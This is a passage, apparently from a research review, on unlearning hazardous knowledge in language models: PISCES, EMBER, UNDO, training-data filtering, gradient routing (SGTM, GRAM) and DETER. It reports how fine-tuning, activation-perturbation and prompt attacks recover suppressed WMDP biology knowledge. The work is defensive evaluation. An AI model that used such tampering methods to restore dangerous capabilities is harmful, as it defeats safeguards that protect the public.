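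PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the fixed vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the model's residual stream (the running sum passed between layers). A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable idea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list the words each direction makes more or less likely, and pick the directions whose lists are full of words for the target concept, such as Harry Potter. They then find the neurons whose vectors contain these directions strongly, set the directions' contribution to a negative value, and put the edited vectors back into the model.

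The PISCES paper tested its method on 11 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 open-ended questions per concept and a language model judging the answers. To test recovery, it fine-tuned the models on text about the concept after removing any text that answered the questions. All scores are percentages of the original model's score.

After PISCES, accuracy in Gemma fell to 14.3% of its original level and returned to 51.5% with retraining, regaining 0.43 of what it had lost. In Llama, it fell to 7.7% and returned to 65.4%, regaining 0.63. Also in Llama, accuracy returned to 93.2% after RMU and to 103.1% after ELM, which trains a LoRA add-on to change the model's predictions about the concept. General ability changed little, with MMLU scores at 97.2% and 99.4% of the original. MEMIT, a fact-editing method, resisted retraining about as well as PISCES in Gemma, with accuracy returning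 to 52.1%, but it had cut MMLU to 56.9% of its original level, so it had probably damaged the model as a whole.

PISCES slowed recovery but did not prevent it. In Llama, more than half of the lost accuracy came back after retraining on text that didn't contain the answers. A later paper by two of the same researchers leaves PISCES out of its main comparison, on the grounds that the method aims to suppress output in open-ended answers and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. The knowledge seems to have survived in a form that open-ended questions didn't bring out, as in the models that Shone and Dunlap examined.

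That later paper, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (June 2026), suggests that erasure fails partly because methods edit only the feed-forward layers. Knowledge is also stored in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first looks up to represent each token. The embedding for "Hogwarts", for example, holds a good deal of information about Harry Potter before any layer has processed it. An attacker who retrains the model can build on that information.

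The paper's method, EMBER, writes each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions,

$$\mathbf{e}_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a direction, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it token $t$ contains, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$ is what the sum leaves out. EMBER keeps only the largest 1% of the coefficients for each direction, so that each one belongs to a small group of tokens. It then picks the directions that occur mainly in words from texts about the concept, has a language model check the choice, and subtracts them from the embeddings of the concept's own words. The edit touches at most 174 tokens in Llama, or 0.14% of its vocabulary.

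Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with existing methods, tested it on 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions, and then fine-tuned the models on a small set of paragraphs about the concept. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, again with recovered shares calculated from the scores. CRISP is a fine-tuning method that suppresses the directions a sparse autoencoder associates with the concept. SNMF finds such directions by factorising the activations and deletes them from the feed-forward weights. The "related topics" column covers questions about neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels.

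| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share | Related topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | – | – | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 0.77 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 0.40 | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 0.82 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 0.44 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 0.11 | 76.4 | 60.4 |

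Editing the embeddings roughly halves the recovered share for both RMU and CRISP. Combining the edit with SNMF looks close to removal, but it lowers scores by 16 points on related topics and nearly 5 on MMLU, much larger drops than with CIR.

The mechanism is a reason for caution, because a model that no longer has a proper representation of "Hogwarts" may fail to understand a question about Hogwarts even if later layers still hold the answer. This may be what happened when Suslik and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model who the main character in Harry Potter is, and it replied by asking for context. An attacker who could put the old embeddings back would presumably be left with something like the plain RMU model, which retraining restored to 70%. In Gemma the attacker might not need the original model, because Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Suslik and colleagues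 acknowledge that an attacker could copy the unedited output version over the edited one. The edits also cover only English tokens. The method therefore seems to remove some knowledge and block access to some more, but the experiments don't show how much of each.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

The clearest evidence about what such methods can achieve comes from an experiment that started with ideal unlearning, as judged by behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English half alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly on both English and Korean text. Real unlearning methods have no such oracle to match.

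Then they retrained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same oracle, learned Korean as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

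The two students produced nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from their weights. Tests of ordinary outputs, including TOFU's forget quality, therefore cannot establish removal on their own. The student that started from random weights learned only from the teacher's outputs, which contained no usable Korean, so any latent Korean in the teacher's weights could not reach it. This suggests that training a new model from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs could be a remedy.

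Lee and colleagues tested whether distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities, also helps when the teacher is imperfect. They unlearned the bilingual model with gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on the forget set. They then distilled each result into a fresh model. All of the students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the oracle. The student of the RMU teacher in the arithmetic experiment did worst, probably because its teacher was poor. That teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

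A fresh student is expensive, because it has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{student} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{teacher} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (an intact copy) to 1 (no trace of the teacher's weights). With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 that meets a noise value of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Most of the damage in this case comes from shrinking the weight. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

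More damage made the model more resistant to retraining but took more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly in line with compute, while for arithmetic it improved little until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. The link between damage and resistance fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that image classifiers resisted retraining better the further unlearning had moved their weights.

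Lee and colleagues give the strongest evidence that any of these methods removes capabilities, because they had an oracle for comparison. But their evidence comes from small models and from skills that are unusually easy to separate. English text contains little Korean, while ordinary biology contains a good deal of what WMDP tests.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, then tested the model with seven kinds of retraining attack. It resisted them better than a model treated with unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody seems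 to have shown that more distillation would fix the problem at this scale.

Distilling a model after unlearning may cost less in practice than it seems, because companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little expense. The method works only if the student model starts from random or badly damaged weights. A student already pretrained on unfiltered text would still have the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

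One member of the team has since become more pessimistic about unlearning, and suspects that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible. On this view, abilities share so many weights that removing one means rebuilding much of the network, which takes a proportionate amount of compute. Removal would then require enough damage to the network, and even that wouldn't guarantee it.

Sondej and Yang found almost the opposite, that unlearning lasted only when it did next to no damage. The disagreement probably comes partly from what each group tried to remove. A language is a broad skill that took up half of the training data in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and there may be no small change that deletes it. A single fact about a virus could be specific enough for a small change to remove. Lee and colleagues also retrained on the forgotten material itself, while Sondej and Yang retrained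 on other facts. Until someone retrains a CIR model on the facts it was meant to forget, the pessimistic view could be right about facts as well.

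## Is a capability harder to restore if the model never learned it?

Lee and colleagues judged their methods against a small model that had never seen Korean. Building such a model for biology or medicine requires a full pretraining run on text without the unwanted documents. Since 2025, several groups have done this with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that fine-tuning restores knowledge of a subject to an unlearned model much faster than it teaches the subject to a model that never learned it. One group also built a model that takes even longer to teach than one pretrained on filtered text.

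### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, first released in 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. To keep a model from learning the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, they left documents about it out of the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues filter the training data in two stages. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that helped run the project. A program counts these terms in every training document and keeps documents with fewer than two, about nine in ten, without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents to judge what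 a text is about. For example, the classifier keeps advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens, even though it contains a blocked term. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much compute as training a model.

They then compared three models with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality and specialised documents. The baseline model got all the documents. The strong filter dropped every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later ones. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the later documents and dropped only 4.96% of them. The filtered models repeated a little of their text to reach the same total. Because everything else matched, a large difference between the models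 almost certainly comes from the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. One was a multiple-choice version designed to stop models from succeeding through shortcuts. The other left the options out of the prompt and checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. The baseline answers about half of the public WMDP biology questions correctly because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it at that level. Filtering reduced accuracy to the level of guessing when the prompt left out the options, and the filtered models also scored below the baseline on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss of unrelated abilities, though EleutherAI mentions slightly lower MMLU scores with the strong filter.

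They also applied circuit breakers to the baseline, both alone and combined with a technique that trains the model while disturbing its activations. These unlearned models scored even lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice, so they would look better if judged by WMDP accuracy alone.

Fine-tuning reversed the order, and the filtered models held up better than those with circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model four times, twice changing all the weights and twice with LoRA. Each run made two passes through WMDP's biology forget set, the papers that the benchmark's questions came from, and took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models with circuit breakers returned to the baseline's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved too, but EleutherAI reports that they were still noticeably worse than the baseline by the end.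 O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering's advantage over unlearning was more than tenfold.

The filtered models had seen little of the subject before the attack, so their improvement is presumably almost all new learning from the attack text. Their curve therefore shows how much a model of this size can learn from 300 million tokens of relevant text.

The difference was clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit breakers soon failed, but the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. RMU did the same as the circuit breakers when Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their Llama model on general web text.

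#### Where the filtered models gave way

One attack did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a fixed change to the activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the other questions. The change worked surprisingly well but failed when the prompt left out the answer options. The researchers suspect it gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

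This supports Feng and colleagues' objection to recovery tests. The same jump in an unlearned model would have looked like evidence of hidden biology knowledge, but these models had read very little of that biology.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the baseline when given them. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still be useful to someone with bad intentions, though this isn't a failure of removal.

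Circuit breakers disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, so filtered models with circuit breakers resisted the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract supplied in the prompt.

The experiment has other limits. The blocklist and the attack text came from the same 24,453 papers, which the benchmark's questions also draw on, so the filter fits this test unusually well. It might more easily miss hazardous material whose vocabulary nobody had collected in advance. O'Brien and colleagues studied one subject and models without instruction training (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be harder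 to get than more training steps, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. For these reasons, EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes tampering harder and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other groups that filtered toxic text out of the training data sometimes got models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts from a small set of documents, whereas a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge.

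### Putting the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, and labels for billions of documents are unreliable. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A more lenient filter lets more hazardous documents through, and the model learns from them.

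Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model on all the text but controls which weights each part of it updates, so that a developer can later delete the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. *Gradient Routing* contrasts this with methods that train a model only through its outputs, which give no control over where in the network learning happens.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the target subject. Write $\theta_{forget}$ for the reserved weights, $\theta_{retain}$ for all the others, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. For a text labelled as the target subject, a training step is

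$$\theta_{forget} \leftarrow \theta_{forget} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{forget}} L, \qquad \theta_{retain} \leftarrow \theta_{retain}.$$

The model uses all its weights to predict the text, but training changes only the reserved ones. When a text is labeled as being about other subjects, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero during prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights, $\theta_{forget}$, to zero.

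The method's main advantage is how it handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in, say, Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish sentence will mostly use and update those weights, because they already predict it best. Gradient measurements in a model trained on English and Spanish stories confirmed this.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaked into the other weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on the stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was $965{,}000/144{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

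#### Seven times the retraining

For the recovery test, Shilov and colleagues trained a larger model, with 254 million parameters, on the English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for it. For comparison, they trained one model on Wikipedia without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). They also applied RMU to an ordinary model. They then fine-tuned each model on half biology and half other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

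| Model | Steps to regain the baseline's loss on biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed seven times as much retraining as the RMU model and the same amount as the strictly filtered model. The original training data, Wikipedia, contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model needed about two thirds that many in retraining, while the RMU model needed only about a tenth, which suggests that the RMU model was recovering biology rather than learning it from scratch.

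SGTM's match with strict filtering could partly reflect general damage to the model. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models were as good as SGTM on general text. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM's curve converged with that of a weakly filtered model, so a little of its resistance may be due to damage. But the damage was small on general subjects, where SGTM's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering.

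The models are very small by current standards and too weak to answer WMDP questions, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text. The researchers expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in the prompt.

#### Modules for several subjects

With data filtering, a developer would have to train two models to give a vetted laboratory one that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get both from one training run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

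GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to the feed-forward block in every layer, with one module per sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary block and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, a layer computes

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{in}),$$

where $m_1$ is always 1 and each other $m_i$ is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it isn't. Virology text always trains the virology module and trains the general weights only some of the time. General text occasionally switches a random module on, so that the model works well either way. With four modules, the developer can choose among 16 combinations.

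Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted the subject as well as the model they are testing, and divide that by the length of the full training. A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

The first GRAM experiment used a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model's compute ratio on those stories was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never read them. Even that model scored well above zero because children's stories are much alike.

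The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language chosen to represent niche code. Switching off a module removed the subject nearly as well as never training on it. To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject and kept its best result. The model treated with MaxEnt after training recovered to nearly the level of the ordinary model. The GRAM model, the filtered model, and a filtered model with a removable LoRA add-on for each subject all resisted recovery well.

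Half a million tokens is just over 1% of the text on each subject that the full model had read. That was enough to expose suppression by MaxEnt, but the test is much weaker than Shilov and colleagues' test, which continued until the knowledge came back. Roland and colleagues say that a larger budget should partly restore even a filtered model.

The small budget matters because GRAM may let traces of sensitive knowledge into the general weights, where a longer attack might recover them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes those weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment, training updated them on half of the sensitive batches.

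GRAM clearly beat filtering in one setting, where Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data. It confined the sensitive subjects much better than either filtering or LoRA, because unlabelled virology text still mostly trained the virology module. The researchers removed the labels at random, though, whereas real classifiers probably miss unusual documents more often than typical ones.

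Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Measured as a compute ratio, the gap between retained and removed subjects widened with model size, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. They note that larger models were still better at predicting the removed subject in absolute terms. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it will. The company notes that the tests measure text prediction rather than performance on useful tasks, and that some sensitive abilities may depend so much on general knowledge that no method can separate them.

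### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering a subject out of the training data does not make it especially hard for the model to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder. They filtered medical text out of a collection of educational web pages, then used some of the removed documents as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent soon ruins a finished model, as described in the first section, but here ordinary training continues and repairs the damage to general ability.

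Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch. The filter removed the most medical 20% of the text, and the ascent steps used the most medical 5%. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted how many fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict held-out PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. They searched for the learning rate that got each model there fastest, so that the test would not understate how quickly an attacker could restore the capability.

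The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Rathi and Radford's token filtering hides individual medical words while keeping the rest of the document.

| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

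At the largest size, the DETER model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered model and about 14 times as many as the one treated with RMU. The gap grew with model size, and the loss on general text barely changed. Biology was affected more, as expected for the field closest to medicine, but at the largest size it was affected less than under RMU or token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six alternatives to gradient ascent in the smallest model, such as training it to give every token equal probability, and none balanced resistance and general ability as well.

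Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered text, so the RMU column shows that unlearning adds little to filtering. It doesn't show the effect of ordinary unlearning.

All the numbers are small. Even the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the attacks overcame every method's protection. Glarou and Jaggi trained one model per setting, none above about a billion parameters, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

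#### What came back with the PubMed loss

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up surprisingly quickly compared with those in the other experiments. They needed 0.1 million tokens, or two or three training steps of 40,960 tokens each, which is too little text to learn medicine from. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed around 90 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues' hadn't caught up after 300 million.

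The main reason is probably that the filtered models had little to catch up on. Before fine-tuning, the largest one's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, and a few steps could close that gap by teaching the model the usual style of research papers. Glarou and Jaggi's other measurements support this. The two researchers recorded the loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions, relative to an unfiltered model, before fine-tuning and when each model caught up on PubMed. These are the figures for the 521-million-parameter models.

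| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Medical question loss before | Medical question loss on catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model's loss on PubMed text caught up, but the model got no better at medical questions. A model can therefore recover its loss on text without recovering the knowledge, and the factor of 20 measures only how long the text loss takes to recover.

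DETER's lead is smaller on the medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining. By the end, the DETER models still did worse on these questions than the filtered models, but no worse than the models with token filtering, which had no training against medicine. This suggests that much of DETER's extra resistance wears off, though it lasts longer than RMU's.

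### No knowledge, or slow to learn

The DETER models were trained on the same filtered collection as the filtered models, and the only difference was that the DETER models also had training steps that pushed them away from medical text. They were therefore exposed to more medical text than the filtered models, yet they took up to 20 times as long to regain the PubMed loss. Their slower recovery can't be due to holding less medical information from their training data. Something about their weights makes fine-tuning on medical text less effective.

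A rough formula shows how this could mislead a tester. Let $T_{never}$ be the number of steps that a never-trained model needs to learn an ability, $s$ the number of steps that an unlearned model saves because some knowledge survived, and $r$ a factor for how much its weights slow the learning down. Then the unlearned model needs about

$$T = r\,(T_{never} - s)$$

steps. Suppose a never-trained model needs 1,000 steps to learn Spanish. An unlearned model that has kept 90% of its Spanish and learns at normal speed needs 100 steps, and anyone can see that the Spanish was still there. If its weights also slow learning by a factor of 20, it needs 2,000 steps, twice as many as the never-trained model. A tester who only counted steps would conclude that the removal was more than complete, even though nine tenths of the Spanish was still in the weights. Real learning isn't this tidy, but the two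 causes can offset each other in the same way.

If an unlearned model relearns a capability faster than a never-trained model learns it from the same training, something useful survived, as Lee and colleagues found for Korean. If it relearns at the same speed or more slowly, the knowledge may be gone, or resistance to retraining may be hiding it.

How badly a model performs before the attack also doesn't show how hard the capability is to restore. Glarou and Jaggi tried a version of DETER in which the ascent steps and ordinary training shared the optimiser's running statistics of past gradients. In the smallest model, this made the medical loss 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when they kept the statistics separate. But both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the filtered model to recover. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the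 first few steps of the attack.

There is some evidence about what the suppressed models contain. The PubMed loss of the 521-million-parameter DETER model was 11.1 above the unfiltered model's. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary, gives a loss of

$$\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8,$$

so if the vocabulary is of about that size, the model predicted medical papers worse than blind guessing would. Its loss on general text was only 0.04 higher than normal. It must therefore be able to tell medical text apart and give confident wrong predictions for it, much as Shone and Dunlap's noisy neurons fire on cybersecurity text. Recognising a subject isn't the same as knowing its facts, though, and a model could do this with very little medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether DETER changes how much medical knowledge remains or only how the model organises it.

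SGTM gives better evidence of removal than DETER, even though it resists relearning no better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues deleted the weights that had learned most of the biology, and the model then relearned it about as fast as one never trained on it. They hadn't trained the model to resist fine-tuning, and apart from the slight general damage, nothing in the method should slow learning, so little could be hiding surviving knowledge. TAR and DETER both train against the subject, so their resistance to fine-tuning is much weaker evidence about what is left in the weights.

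Whether a model must lose the knowledge or only resist relearning it depends on the purpose. A developer who publishes a model's weights mainly wants to make misuse harder, so resistance is useful whether or not the knowledge is gone. Glarou and Jaggi claim no more than this. Resistance doesn't help a person who wants their address deleted if the address is still in the weights. It is also less dependable than removal, since it is known to hold only against the kinds of training that someone has tried, and another optimiser or better-chosen data might get around it.

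## Which tests separate removal from suppression?

There are many tests for whether a model has lost a capability, and they can give opposite results on the same model. Two studies compare these tests. One runs many attacks on many unlearned models, and the other runs several tests on models whose true state the experimenter knows.

### Prompt attacks and changes to the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn WMDP's biology material, and saved eight versions of the model from each run. They added a TAR model published by Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65 models, and attacked each one in 11 ways.

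Five attacks only add text to the prompt. Two search for an effective string of tokens using the model's gradients, one searches for strings to which the model assigns high probability, one has another language model write the text, and one uses a prefix written by hand. The other six attacks, called model tampering, change the model. Two perturb its activations, one deletes 15% of its weights, and three fine-tune it on Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack makes the same change for every question, so it can't work by supplying the answer to each one.

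The table covers the best version from each method. The WMDP columns give percent accuracy on the biology questions before and after the most successful attack of each kind. MT-Bench grades long written answers out of 10. The recovered shares are for the tampering attacks and are calculated from the reported scores.

| Method | WMDP after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | MMLU | MT-Bench |
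|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.91 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 1.02 | 59 | 7.6 |
| PB&J (deletes directions in the activations) | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 | 63 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.70 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.84 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.88 | 59 | 7.1 |
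| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.93 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.19 | 54 | 1.2 |

Prompts raised accuracy by at most 14 points, while tampering raised it by at least 31 points for every method except TAR. Circuit breakers scored best on the researchers' own measure, which rewards low WMDP accuracy and penalizes lost general ability. But tampering recovered nine tenths of what circuit breakers had suppressed. Testing with prompts alone would have made the circuit breaker model look close to ideal.

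TAR's resistance to recovery is weak evidence of removal because the model could barely write a useful answer. MT-Bench scores for the TAR and gradient-difference models fell from 7.8 to just over 1. MMLU understates this damage, with drops of only 10 and 12 points respectively.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can stand in for prompt attacks not yet invented. They fine-tuned the models on biology papers in two ways, using LoRA or updating all the weights. The more successful of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers who built the unlearned models couldn't see. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, though it can be far too cautious, as with circuit breakers (66% and 28%).

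The milder attacks, such as pruning, perturbing activations and fine-tuning on Wikipedia, were better at predicting which models would tend to be vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to prompt results modestly improved the prediction of the worst prompt attack, from a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Tampering results on WMDP predicted little for a different set of biology questions, written by the UK institute. The 65 models all come from one original model, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be.

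*Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, the 2024 workshop version, reports that undoing unlearning takes 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. The final version gives 16 steps and states that all the fine-tuning runs stayed within that limit, but its appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the shortest run, in which a single update on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues had no never-trained model, but the 64 papers, like Łucki and colleagues' five abstracts, are too little text to have taught the answers.

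### Trying the tests on models with a known answer

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make the models forget the cities of 48 of them. For comparison, Kaleem trained models that never saw those 48 facts, and also built models that certainly still held them by applying NPO only to the upper layers and freezing the rest. The frozen lower layers computed exactly what they had before, so they still held the cities no matter how poorly the model answered.

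A useful test should distinguish the deliberately suppressed models from the never-taught ones. Kaleem measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person gets a higher score in one model than a randomly chosen forgotten person gets in the other. A value of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the models, and 1 means it always can.

Linear probes and retraining separated removal from suppression, but output tests did not. Asking for the birth city scored 0.52 to 0.55, and rewording the question scored 0.51 to 0.58. Linear probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89, and retraining on half of the forgotten people and testing on the other half scored 0.65 to 0.80.

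The internal tests gave conflicting results for ordinary unlearning. In Qwen3, probes found about as little in the NPO and RMU models as in the never-taught one, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.62. Retraining still recovered cities, with AUROCs of 0.82 for RMU and 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO. The RMU result is convincing, but the NPO figures are close to 0.5 for a test on 48 people. Kaleem also had only one never-taught model in the retraining test, so it isn't clear how much such figures vary by chance. Either way, a probe at chance level is not enough to establish removal.

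Every unlearned model assigned the right city a far lower probability than a model never taught about the person did. In Qwen3 the gap was 8 nats for RMU, which makes the city about 3,000 times less probable, and 23 to 46 nats for NPO. Kaleem recommends this check because it needs only output probabilities and a never-taught model. It shows that unlearning pushed the city's probability too low, but it doesn't quite show that the model still knows the city. A model that recognised the 48 names and lowered the probability of every city for them would produce the same result. Comparing the right city's probability with those of the 11 wrong ones would show whether the model still knows the city or only recognises the names.

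### Five tests, in order

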